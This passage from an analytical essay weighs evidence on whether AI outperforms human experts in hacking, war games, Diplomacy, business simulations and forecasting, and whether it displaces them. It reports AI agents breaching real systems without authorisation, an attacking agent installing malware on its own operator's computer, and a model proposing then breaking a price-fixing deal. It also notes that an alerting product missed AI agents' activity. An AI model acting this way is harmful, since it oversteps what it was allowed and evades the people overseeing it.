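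No people competed on the same code, so the contest didn't test whether AI was better than people. Because the flaws were planted, their total number was known, unlike in searches of real software, and the systems missed 23% of them. The results are more than a year old. In May 2026, AISI wrote that defenders had reported significant advances in finding flaws with newer models, though such reports rarely include a human comparison.

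In 2026 AI agents also accessed real organisations' systems without authorisation. *Sanford Cyber Cup Students Confront an AI That Attacked on Its Own*, from the Sanford School of Public Policy, reports that one such breach that summer alarmed the industry.

### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

When a software company publishes a fix, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong, and then attack anyone who has not yet installed it. If attackers need 20 days to do this and a hospital needs 30 days to test and install the fix, the hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the hospital's to 15, the exposure grows to 14 days, even though the hospital works twice as fast. If the hospital could install the fix within 12 hours, it would not be exposed.

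This is why Haigh advises organisations to find and fix flaws within hours, not days. AI can write a fix quickly, but it can't always speed up testing and installing it. A hospital may have to check that a fix doesn't disable its scanners, wait until it can switch them off, or get the manufacturer's approval. Some old equipment no longer gets fixes, and Haigh recommends taking equipment offline if its owner can't scan it for flaws, fix it or monitor it properly. Attackers have fewer people to consult and can tolerate more failures. Buterin's hope that defenders with strong AI can keep up is therefore more plausible for a web browser that updates itself overnight than for a hospital.

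Cheaper attacks also put more organisations at risk. If a break-in costs $10,000 in expert labour, a criminal has little reason to attack a dental practice that has a one in 20 chance of paying a $5,000 ransom, because the expected income is only $250. At $168 a break-in, the same attack would be profitable on average. The criminal's real costs would be higher than AISI's $168, which covers only the AI's cost in successful runs, but costs don't have to fall that low for small organisations to become worth attacking.

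Defence has become cheaper too. In DARPA's contest, each successful task, such as proving that a flaw existed or fixing it, cost about $152. Defenders of widely used software have an important advantage because one fix can protect every user who installs it, while an attacker has to pay again for each new target. This advantage doesn't apply to weaknesses in how an organisation has set up its own network, since every organisation has to find and correct its own mistakes.

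Much also depends on whether the two sides' AI systems find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the defender's AI finds 77 of them, the rate in DARPA's contest, and the defender fixes them all. If the attacker uses the same model and it misses the same 23, the attacker finds nothing. If the attacker's model also finds 77% of flaws but its misses are unrelated to the defender's, it will find about 18 of the remaining 23, and one may be enough for an attack. Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens a large group of AI attackers but helps a defender who searches first.

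Defenders can search first only if they get strong models before attackers do. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Mythos to a small number of trusted organisations, and OpenAI later said it would do something similar, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). These limits work until attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere, perhaps one that anyone can download and run without safeguards. In 2025 AISI found that downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones at hacking. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, but AISI could not say whether downloadable models would soon match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

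A head start of a few months is long enough for a company that installs fixes in days, but does little for one that takes a year. I expect attackers to gain more at first, because they can adopt AI faster than most organisations can change how they maintain their systems. Over a longer period, defenders could gain more, especially if software makers use AI to remove flaws before release.

### Beating a defender who responds

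A defender who is watching can stop an attack at any step. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and each has a 5% chance of alerting someone who then stops it. The attack succeeds only 19% of the time, even if the attacker never makes a mistake. AISI notes that its earlier ranges had no active defenders and that models were not penalized for setting off alarms. A model could therefore solve them with methods that would be detected and stopped on a defended network.

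However, when AISI ran AI agents against a test copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity. The test did not show whether a security team would have noticed the agents. Haigh says the Zero Energy results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable team.

The closest thing to a test of AI against live opponents was the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in April 2026, which The Star describes. Seven security professionals spent two days attacking the networks of eleven teams. Ten were student teams that had won regional contests. Anthropic entered the other, made up entirely of AI agents working with little human help. The AI team had up to 32 agents, and each student team had eight members. The AI team came seventh of the eleven. Two of the attackers concentrated on the AI team while the others attacked the students,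 which makes the scores hard to compare exactly.

The attackers also used AI, under close supervision. One of their agents broke into a machine while the man directing it was out buying lunch. Another installed malicious software on its own operator's computer to learn what the software did. The competition tested autonomous AI only as a defender, and only against students, so it can't show whether an autonomous attacker would beat professional defenders.

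To test whether an AI system outperforms human attackers, researchers could have it and a leading human team take turns against the same professional defenders, who would not know which they were facing. An attack would fail if the defenders detected and stopped it. The human attackers should have AI tools in one version of the test but not in another, because beating unaided people is a lower standard. Cost and time should count too, since an AI system that needs a thousand attempts to succeed will usually attract attention.

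Such a test would need many repetitions. If the human attackers truly succeed half the time and the AI succeeds 80% of the time, researchers would need about 40 exercises with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That many are hard to arrange when every exercise occupies a security team for days. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges. If those defences were automatic, the exercises would be easier to repeat, but they would not measure performance against human defenders.

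The defenders should then get records of the AI's attacks and a few months to study them before the researchers repeat the test. A security team that knows an AI attacker's habits might set traps for it, much as people learned to trap KataGo. The developer could also update the AI in the meantime, as Libratus's developers did. If the AI still did better than the human attackers in the second round, that would show it is better than they are against defenders who adapt.

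## War, politics and business: do wins in bounded contests carry over?

Wars, national elections and struggles between large companies give AI little practice, and the rules change from one contest to the next. A general may face weapons that didn't exist in the previous war. These contests are also too rare to show who is best. A strategist who truly wins 60% of evenly matched contests would need about 200 contests to have an 80% chance of showing that the record wasn't luck.

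Researchers have therefore tested AI on smaller contests, such as simulated dogfights, board games, war games and imaginary companies. These contests give results quickly, but they are good evidence about real wars and markets only if success there depends on the same skills.

### Reasons for and against transfer

Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, thinks some of the skills carry over. He doesn't expect the tactics of chess or StarCraft II to work in battle, but he thinks armies would benefit from general qualities that AI has shown across games. It reacts fast, watches the whole map at once, coordinates many units and rarely makes careless mistakes. Grzegorz Komincz, the professional who lost 5–0 to AlphaStar, said he had realised how much his own play relied on forcing opponents into mistakes. Language models add to this argument because they are trained on text about history,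 law and business, so they start each contest with some relevant knowledge. They can also be run through simulations far more often than a human staff could.

Scharre reports that OpenAI's Dota 2 program won 99.4% of more than 7,000 online games, but engineers had to modify it whenever the game's developer added characters or items. When an audience picked a poor set of characters for the program, it kept to its usual tactics and played badly. A language model can at least read a description of a new rule. But enemies develop weapons in secret, so simulators leave them out, and governments keep records of past decisions classified for decades.

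Speed helps less than one might expect. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, imagines governments whose AI systems exchange dozens of moves a day, too fast for leaders to follow. He tried such exchanges with three chatbots and calls the evidence anecdotal. Even at that pace, troops would still take days or weeks to arrive, just as political campaigns have to wait for voters. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that leaders in a crisis sometimes need to slow events down so that tempers can cool. If Barak and Edelman are right that nobody can see far ahead, better planning also helps less as a contest gets longer.

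### Dogfights

AI's most one-sided military win came in a flight simulator. In 2020 DARPA's AlphaDogfight contest matched an AI pilot built by Heron Systems against an experienced human pilot. Scharre gives the score as 15–0 to the AI. The AI often fired head-on as the two aircraft flew towards each other, a shot that human pilots are not allowed to practise because the aircraft could collide. It learned this tactic during training, without anyone programming it.

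The simulator gave the AI exact data on its opponent's position, which a real aircraft has to estimate with sensors. Crashing also had no real consequences. Imperfect sensors would reduce the AI's advantage in a real fight, but risking a collision might still help it, because an air force can accept losing an aircraft with nobody on board.

In 2023, AI flew a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A, in practice dogfights against a piloted F-16 over California. The flights showed that the software could fight outside a simulator, and the safety pilots on board did not have to take over. DARPA did not announce which side won, so the flights did not show whether the software was better than a human pilot.

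Even a clear win in dogfighting would cover only a small part of war. A dogfight lasts minutes, and both pilots know what they are trying to do. In a war, a commander also has to decide whether to send the aircraft, and an enemy who keeps losing dogfights can avoid them and bomb the airfields instead.

### Diplomacy

Unlike dogfights, the board game Diplomacy tests whether a player can win with the help of rivals. According to *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), seven players compete to control a majority of 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and they have to form alliances to do it. All players move at the same time, so they can't check whether an ally has kept a promise before committing to their own moves.

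Scharre notes that self-play alone is poor preparation for bargaining with people, so developers have to train Diplomacy programs on human games too. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, which combined a language model that wrote messages with a planning program that chose moves. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game. This was a real success in a contest that mixes strategy and negotiation, but the league was open to non-experts, each round of talks lasted only a few minutes, and the other players did not know that one of them was an AI. If they had known, they might have refused to ally with it or looked for its weaknesses.

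Later work has made such systems more general. *DipLLM* (2025) adapts a language model to the version of the game without messages. It explains that earlier programs needed huge amounts of game data because the number of possible move combinations can be between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) got ordinary language models to play complete games, including messages, with no special training. The larger models did best. But a ranking of models doesn't measure how well they would play against strong humans, so Cicero's games are still better evidence on that.

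### Crises: skill or style?

War games more closely resemble the decisions that governments fear getting wrong. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announcement, and the options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a leader's action with a more violent one, and only that leader knew it was an accident.

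The games between different models had these results:

| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

Claude was the best player without a deadline, and GPT-5.2 was the best with one. If deadlines made no difference, chance would produce a swing as large as Claude's about 6% of the time, and one as large as GPT-5.2's about as often. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else about those scenarios may have caused the change. Whether the cause was the deadlines or something else, a ranking that depends this much on the scenario is a poor predictor of which model would do best in the next crisis.

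One game shows how an opponent's past behaviour can mislead. GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns. On the last turn before the deadline, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 ordered a large nuclear strike, which the game's accident rule turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had not seen how GPT-5.2 acted when it was about to lose.

Payne's game measures skill only as its scoring rule defines it, and no people took part. A leader who gains territory by using nuclear weapons may win the game, though few governments would consider that a success. None of the models ever made a concession, even when they were losing badly.

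Most other studies of this kind measure decision-making style. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, in many versions. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time, depending on the model. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it can't show whether the 8% rate reflects good judgment or too much caution. These styles also aren't very stable. When the researchers asked the same escalation question five times, the models gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases.

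*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people in four crisis simulations. The models' choices were similar to people's at first and then diverged. The comparison measures only how closely the models' choices match people's. People handle some crises badly, so a model that differs from them could be doing better or worse.

Predictions are easier to score than decisions. In Payne's games without deadlines, Claude's forecasts of its opponent's next action were off by an average of 85 points and Gemini's by 149, on a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000. If experienced diplomats made the same forecasts from the same information, researchers would have a human baseline for at least one part of crisis management.

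### An election game that people won

AI did worse than people in one simplified political contest. For *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments in which each entrant divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. In each match, whoever made more trips to a state won it, and whoever won more states won the match.

No division of trips beats every other. A candidate who makes 11 trips to every state loses to one who makes 20 trips to each of five states and ignores the rest. That candidate can lose to someone who makes 21 trips to each of four of the same five states. A good entrant has to guess what most of the others will do and go slightly further. The winner of the first tournament, which was for people only, made 21 trips to each of two states, 17 to another, 13 to each of two more, and between three and five to each of the rest.

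The second tournament had 207 human entries and one from each of several popular language models. People took the top ten places, but there were too few AI entries for this to prove much, so the researchers ran a third tournament with equal numbers of human and AI entries. They conclude that people did better overall, because the models' entries were simpler and more alike.

The entries date from autumn 2025, so newer models might do better. The human entrants were volunteers, nearly half of them students, competing for prizes such as a signed popular-science book. The humans' win is still notable because models of the same generation were already far ahead of most people in programming contests, which don't require guessing what a crowd will do.

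All-pay auctions resemble politics and war even more closely, but they seem to have had no such test. In these auctions, the highest bidder wins but everyone pays what they bid, much as the losers of election campaigns and arms races don't get their money back. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists 15 studies that compare language models with people in strategic games, and none covers an all-pay auction.

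### Picking winners in business

AI has done much better at judging other people's ventures. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) chose 30 technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter in autumn 2025. All had started after the models' training data ended. The forecasters read summaries of about 500 words, which left out the projects' names and the amounts raised so far, and predicted which projects would raise the most.

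Each AI system compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons, each making only a few. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper, without computers, while being filmed.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, picked the better of two projects 79% of the time. The best human, one of the investors, scored 67% in the paper's detailed results but about 60% in its summary. The higher figure fits the investor's other scores better. If that investor and Gemini were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between their rankings about 6% of the time. The managers' combined ranking was right on 56% of pairs, which is not clearly better than guessing.

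But investors make most of their money from a few big successes, and the projects raised anything from $10 to $481,926. So Csaszar and colleagues also looked at each forecaster's top five picks. The managers' picks raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects, about the same share as the leading models' picks. The best investor's picks raised only 50% as much as those five projects. AI was therefore clearly better than the managers at ranking all the projects, but not at finding the few that raised the most.

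The investors were students or recent graduates with professional experience, not people with famous records. In *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, Smelser (2026) quotes Csaszar as saying that strategy has not yet had its equivalent of Deep Blue's win. He points out that chess had a world champion to beat, but nobody knows who the best business strategist is.

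More importantly, the tournament tested how well forecasters judged contests, not how well they could compete in them. Their forecasts could not change how much a project raised, and no rival read a forecast and cut its prices in response.

### AI in charge of competing companies

Researchers have also begun to test how AI systems act, by having them run simulated companies against each other. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) put eight firms with identical resources in one market for 500 simulated days. Each firm's AI set prices, ordered stock, advertised and paid for research, without seeing its rivals' accounts.

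On average, GPT-6 Astra gained about $117,000, GPT-5.6 Sol about $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max about $8,000. The other five models lost money and did worse than a simple program that followed fixed rules, though the researchers had searched for those rules because they worked well in this market. Writing a sensible plan is evidently easier for models than competing. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) cites earlier research in which leading models produced coherent business strategies but struggled to respond to competitors.

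The two best models also affected their rivals differently. Yan and colleagues reran the market, replacing each model in turn with the fixed-rule program. Compared with those reruns, the other firms were about $350,000 better off in total with Astra in the market, but about $221,000 worse off with Sol. A company can therefore do well without hurting its rivals, which makes "winning" harder to define in business than in chess.

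In *FM-Bench*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether success against weak opposition carries over. They had 15 models each manage a football club for 20 simulated years, buying players, negotiating contracts and investing in youth training. First each model competed against 15 clubs run by fixed scripts. Then all 15 models competed against each other and one scripted club in a single league.

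Claude Fable 5 came first both times, but much of the order changed. Kimi K2.6 fell from second to ninth, and MiniMax M3 rose from 14th to seventh. The rank correlation between the two orders is about 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The best models won the league year after year against scripts, but when models played each other, the champion kept the title only twice in 19 attempts because rivals bid for the same players. The shared league ran only once, so some of the reshuffling may be luck, but skill against fixed opponents seems to carry over only in part.

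The rankings also depended on how long the games ran. In one set of games against the scripts, the ranking after five years had a correlation of just 0.19 with the final ranking. DeepSeek V4 Pro led after both five and ten years but finished 12th, so stopping at either point to save money would have meant picking the wrong winner.

Six people also played against the scripted clubs. Their best score was 74.6, compared with Claude Fable 5's average of 90.9, and four of them lost their jobs for good by about the middle of the game. But none had played before, so this compares AI with beginners. The models typically made 30 offers for every player they signed, and failed to learn what sellers would accept even after hundreds of rejections. The people were better at dropping a policy that wasn't working.

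Simulated markets also leave out the law. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, had three models run competing vending machines for a simulated year and let them email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Real companies could be prosecuted for agreeing on a minimum price, so a strategy that makes money in the simulation might be illegal in a real market.

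### What would count as evidence

None of these studies tests an AI against expert strategists in a long contest with real stakes. Such a test would probably be easiest to run in business. A chain with several hundred shops could randomly assign each one an AI manager, an experienced human manager, or an experienced manager with AI tools. All would have the same budget and legal limits, and nearby competitors would respond as they normally do. The chain would compare profits after three years. This would show which kind of management runs shops best, but it wouldn't test decisions a chain may face only once in a generation, such as whether it needs shops at all.

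Local elections are common enough to allow repeated tests in politics. An AI could plan one side's campaign and an experienced consultant the other's in 200 evenly matched council races, enough to detect a true AI win rate of 60%. The candidates would have to accept whichever adviser they were given, and a presidential campaign would still differ from these races in money, scrutiny and the number of people trying to interfere.

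To test AI at commanding in war, an AI and an experienced military staff could take turns commanding the same forces in exercises against the same professional opponents. The AI should get only the reports that a headquarters would get, including late and false ones. The organisers should change something important partway through, such as giving the enemy a new weapon or having an ally withdraw. The opponents should study how the AI fights before a second round, for the same reasons as in tests of hacking. Nobody knows how well success in exercises predicts success in war, because few commanders fight enough wars to check.

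Such tests are slow and expensive, and few companies or candidates would let a random draw decide whether an AI takes control. Armies have more reason to run them, but also more reason to keep the results secret, because an army that found an AI outperformed its own staff would gain little by telling its enemies.

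## Whether better performance displaces human experts

An AI that won all these tests might still not replace the generals, consultants and shop managers it beat. Forecasters often conflate three events that can happen years apart. The first is AI beating experts who work without it. The second is AI alone doing as well as experts who use AI, so that the expert adds nothing. The third is organisations ceasing to rely on experts.

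AI can displace people before it outperforms them, because employers may choose AI that is worse but much cheaper. A campaign with 20,000 text messages to answer will probably use AI even if its volunteers write better replies.

### When a person improves the result

A person can improve an AI's answers by making different mistakes or by knowing something the AI doesn't. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use a formula that shows how much different mistakes matter. If a person is wrong with probability h and an AI with probability m, then

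chance that both are wrong = hm + ρ√(h(1 − h) × m(1 − m))

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. Suppose each gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right. With independent errors, both are wrong only 4% of the time, so a team that always knew whom to believe would be right 96% of the time. If ρ is 0.8, both are wrong 16.8% of the time, and the same team would be right only 83.2% of the time. The formula covers teams that choose between two finished answers, but people who discuss a problem with an AI may find an answer that neither had at the start.

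Human-AI teams don't always know which member to believe, and this matters more as the AI improves. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, the person is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, they disagree on about 23, and the AI is right on 19 of those. A person who decides each disagreement has to pick the right side about 83% of the time to match the AI alone. If they pick the right side only 75% of the time, the team's accuracy falls to about 93%.

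Adding a person to an AI system can raise or lower its accuracy. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* describes Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's review of 106 experiments, in which human-AI teams on average did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person and the AI. In one task, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, AI spotted fake hotel reviews 73% of the time and people 55%, but the two together reached only 69%. Malone thinks that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and since then AI has come to outperform people in many more tasks.

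*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that, in theory, a person who weighs an AI's advice correctly can't do worse with it than without it. Advice hurts when the person weighs it wrongly, for example by counting the same information twice. A trader who has read the same news story as an AI would make this mistake by treating the AI's agreement as a second piece of evidence.

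People also may not know how good the AI is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that this matters little if the person and the AI tend to err in opposite directions, because a cautious person can then use the advice and be sure of improving on average. If they tend to err in the same direction, a guaranteed improvement requires the AI to be more informative or the person less accurate. GPT-5 tended to err in the same direction as people, both on ForecastBench and in predictions of 43 social-science experiments. Telling the model to disagree usually didn't reverse this. The strength of the correlation on ForecastBench is doubtful, because the reported errors are about twice what a forecaster who always said 50% would make.

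Recent results from adversarial domains are mixed. In the venture tournament described earlier, teams of people and AI did not beat the best AI alone, according to NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?* Debaters coached by an AI still lost to it. But in the Codegate hacking final of July 2026, teams of people and AI finished well ahead of an AI working alone, so people still improved performance there.

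Human experts' private information may remain an advantage for longer. A buyer who has dealt with a supplier for ten years may know that its owner wants to retire and will accept a low price for a quick sale. An AI could not learn this by reasoning alone, but the buyer could tell it, which would end the advantage.

### Human-engine teams in chess

Chess has the longest record of teams that combine humans and engines. In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each man consulting an engine. The match ended 3–3. In 2005, two American amateurs who were good at using engines won an online tournament whose entrants included grandmasters with engines.

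*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances by teams of humans and engines between 2005 and 2008 with about as many by engines alone, using a stronger engine from 2013 to evaluate the moves. The teams produced 42 of the 50 performances that most often matched the move that engine rated best. But they did slightly worse than the engines alone when the study ranked performances by average error size. People were therefore probably still helping, though not by every measure.

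In 2014 a team of four people and several computers won a chess tournament that engines had also entered alone. The team's captain was an engineer with no official rating, according to a passage from David Epstein's *Range* quoted in O'Nolan's *Centaurs of vibe coding*. In a similar event in 2017, an engine came first and the best human-engine team came third. Single tournaments involve luck, but the date given earlier for the end of the human contribution, 2013, may be a few years too early.

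People kept contributing for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes beating the Russian correspondence champion in 2017 with a new idea on the 12th move. Engines had missed it because it at first seemed to lose a piece. Edwards later won the world correspondence title, but with only two wins, one of them due to a clerical error. He says strong events now regularly end without a win because everyone has access to neural-network engines. A commenter in the Lichess discussion *ELO rating* counted 126 draws and no wins in the world final that began in 2022.

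The draws suggest that play has reached the skill ceiling, where nobody can add much. They don't prove that people add nothing, since two equally helpful people would also draw. People kept helping for about 10 years in ordinary games and perhaps 15 in correspondence chess, counting from 2006, when an engine first had a higher rating than any human.

The change was much quicker in Go. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes the writer Gwern, who thinks that people could help the best Go programs for a year at most. A reader objected that games with full information and few options are a poor guide to the rest of life. The objection is reasonable, because diplomats and company directors often have private information to offer an AI system, whereas chess players have none.

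Professional chess has nevertheless survived. The Spectator's *Man and machine* reports that a version of the engine Leela that starts each game without one of its knights beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, 14–2 in fast online games. People still compete for world titles, and FIDE (2026), the international chess federation, announced that Carlsen had won a new one that year. Audiences want to watch people play even though a phone could play better.

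### Radiology since 2016

Radiology is the usual example of a forecast that failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10%. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025).

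Hinton was wrong about jobs but closer to the truth about performance. He has since said that he meant only image analysis. Narayanan, who expects AI to spread slowly, concedes in his slides *AI as Normal Technology* that the growth in radiology does not seem to reflect any identified ability at which radiologists outperform AI. According to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026), the head of New York's public hospital system said that AI is now better than people at spotting breast cancer and that his hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulation allowed it. His claim needs better evidence, because he would save money by replacing radiologists and many studies comparing AI with doctors have weak designs.

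Several things have kept radiologists in work. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Nobody is sure who would be liable if an AI missed a tumour. Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, so a program that reads scans does only part of their job.

Demand has grown too. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI made scans cheaper and faster. Rising demand protects jobs only while it keeps up with productivity. If AI let each radiologist read twice as many scans and demand rose by another 25%, hospitals would need 37.5% fewer radiologists.

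AI has not yet displaced radiologists. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *This job has become the ultimate case study* that the US government projects radiology employment will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. She also reports that 1,041 of the 1,357 medical devices with AI that American regulators had approved were for radiology. But most of these do narrow tasks. An Aidoc system that drafts whole reports was still investigational at the end of November 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026).

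Having a radiologist check the AI's readings may eventually add more errors than it removes. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University, quoted in El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo*, points out that even a system that is better on average will make some mistakes a person would not. The radiologist has to find these among many correct readings. For example, if the AI misreads 20 scans in 1,000, a radiologist who corrects half of those but wrongly changes 2% of the other 980 leaves about 30 errors instead of 20.

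### What slows replacement

Law can delay the replacement of human experts indefinitely, however capable AI becomes. A British company must have at least one human director, and voters can't elect an AI system to office. But if a director signs whatever the AI recommends, the human may keep only the title.

Access to secrets is easier to arrange. A defence ministry won't send its war plans to an AI company's servers, so an AI running there would have to advise without them. The ministry can instead run a model on its own computers, but it then has to buy the hardware and persuade its security officials to approve it, and the model may not be the best one available.

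An AI that makes fewer mistakes than a human expert can still be the worse choice if its mistakes are much more expensive. Suppose a human negotiator makes a $10,000 mistake in one deal out of 100, and an AI makes a $1 million mistake in one out of 1,000. The AI makes mistakes a tenth as often, but they cost an average of $1,000 a deal, compared with $100 for the human. It is also hard to show that disasters are rare. A company would need about 3,000 deals without one to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. A supermarket's purchasing department could collect that many, but a bank that advises on mergers handles too few deals.

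Trust depends partly on the same evidence and partly on whom people want to deal with. A union leader may reject a program's offer even though a human manager could have persuaded her to accept the same one. In that case the manager is still better at the job, even if the program writes better offers.

### Does rivalry shorten the delay?

By one argument, competition will push people out of adversarial domains much faster than out of medicine, even if nobody wants that, because opponents take advantage of slow decisions. If one trading firm reacts to news in a millisecond and another waits ten seconds for a person's approval, the first firm takes the profit. The second has to remove the person or stop making that kind of trade. Hospitals can wait to make this change because they have no opponent who takes advantage of a slow radiologist.

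The argument that competition will displace human experts needs three conditions. The AI must perform better alone than with a human expert, parties that are slow to remove their experts must soon be worse off, and no rule can bind all sides equally. American hospitals do not meet the third condition. They compete for patients, but none can gain by dropping its radiologists while Medicare refuses to pay for scans that only an AI has read.

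Trading firms meet these conditions for very fast decisions. On large exchanges, programs quote prices and place orders without anyone approving each one, though people still choose the strategies and set limits on losses. Firms that automate carelessly can also lose out to rivals. In 2012, faulty software cost Knight Capital about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes, and a competitor soon bought the firm. For slower bets that depend on judgement, the public record described earlier shows no lasting advantage for AI, so firms have had less reason to remove people.

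Security teams have also handed the quickest decisions to software. Filters block suspicious emails and programs without human approval, because no team could read every message. But people generally still decide whether to shut down a hospital's network, since a false alarm could harm patients. Attackers worry less about such harm, so they will probably automate sooner, which would force defenders to respond faster. Even so, the professional attackers in the student competition described earlier supervised their AI agents closely, and they have no competitive reason to stop doing so until the agents are more reliable.

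In armed forces, the pressure to let machines act on their own is clearest where people have no time to act or can't communicate. Some warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because the crew would have only seconds to decide. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its operator, and some drones can now steer themselves for the last part of the flight to a target the operator has chosen. The US military's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

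These decisions all take seconds or less. No army is known to have let AI choose its war aims or command a campaign without officers, though armies would have reasons to hide it. Mobilising troops takes days, so an hour of discussion among generals adds little delay. Rivalry could still push armies to hand these larger decisions to AI if its plans were plainly better and the generals kept making them worse, but nobody has yet shown that its plans are better.

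### How long the gap might last

The delays below start when AI alone does as well as experts who use AI. They are rough guesses, because only chess, Go and parts of trading have gone far enough to provide a record. They also assume that AI does not transform law and government in the meantime.

| Domain | Main cause of delay | Possible delay before AI replaces most experts |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Audiences want human players | Indefinite |
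| Trading | Proving that a method works; limits on losses | Months for fast trades, 1–5 years for slower ones |
| Cybersecurity | Harm from false alarms; access to systems | Under a year for attackers, 1–5 years for defenders |
| Persuasion | Trust; rules on advertising and disclosure | Under a year for text messages, many years for personal contact |
| Negotiation | Liability; too few deals to measure rare disasters | 1–3 years for routine purchases, 5–15 for major deals |
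| War | Secrecy, law and fear of catastrophe | Months for split-second defence, 10 years or more for command in peacetime |
| Politics | Law and voters' wishes | A few years for advisers, indefinite for office-holders |
| Business rivalry | Directors' legal duties; slow feedback | 2–10 years for many managers, longer for chief executives |

The delay between AI outperforming human experts and replacing them is hardest to predict in war. An army at peace can keep its officers for decades without finding out whether AI would make better decisions without them, but an army that is losing a war may give AI control within weeks, before anyone has tested whether it commands better than they do.

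## Estimating the date for a single contest

To estimate how long experts will keep their work, we first need to estimate the date by which AI can outperform them. Forecasters have four main ways to do this for a single contest. They can extend the trend in AI's scores, extend the trend in the length of tasks it can complete, assume AI will take as long to overtake people as it did in a similar contest, or consult experts and prediction markets.

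### Dividing the gap by the rate

If AI's scores are improving steadily towards a known human score, then

time to parity = gap between AI and people / AI's improvement per year

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published figures for ForecastBench that fit this formula. The figures use a version of the Brier score in which lower is better and always answering 50% earns 0.25. Superforecasters scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5, the best AI model, scored 0.101. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so at that rate they would close the gap of 0.020 in about 15 months.

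The estimated date depends heavily on the rate of improvement. Parity would take 30 months instead of 15 if AI improved half as fast, and 7.5 months if it improved twice as fast. Even when the rate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the possible dates therefore extend much further after the central estimate than before it. Suppose the rate is probably about 0.016 a year and almost certainly between 0.006 and 0.026. Parity then takes between 9 and 40 months, which is 6 months sooner than the central estimate or 25 months later. If there is any chance that progress stops altogether, there is the same chance that parity never comes, and the average wait is infinite. A forecaster should therefore give a median instead.

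The institute's own estimates had this long late tail. It fitted a straight line to the leading models' results, which put parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. For market questions alone, the central date was March 2026, with an interval from 12 months earlier to 33 months later. The early end, March 2025, had already passed without parity, so a careful forecaster would have excluded it.

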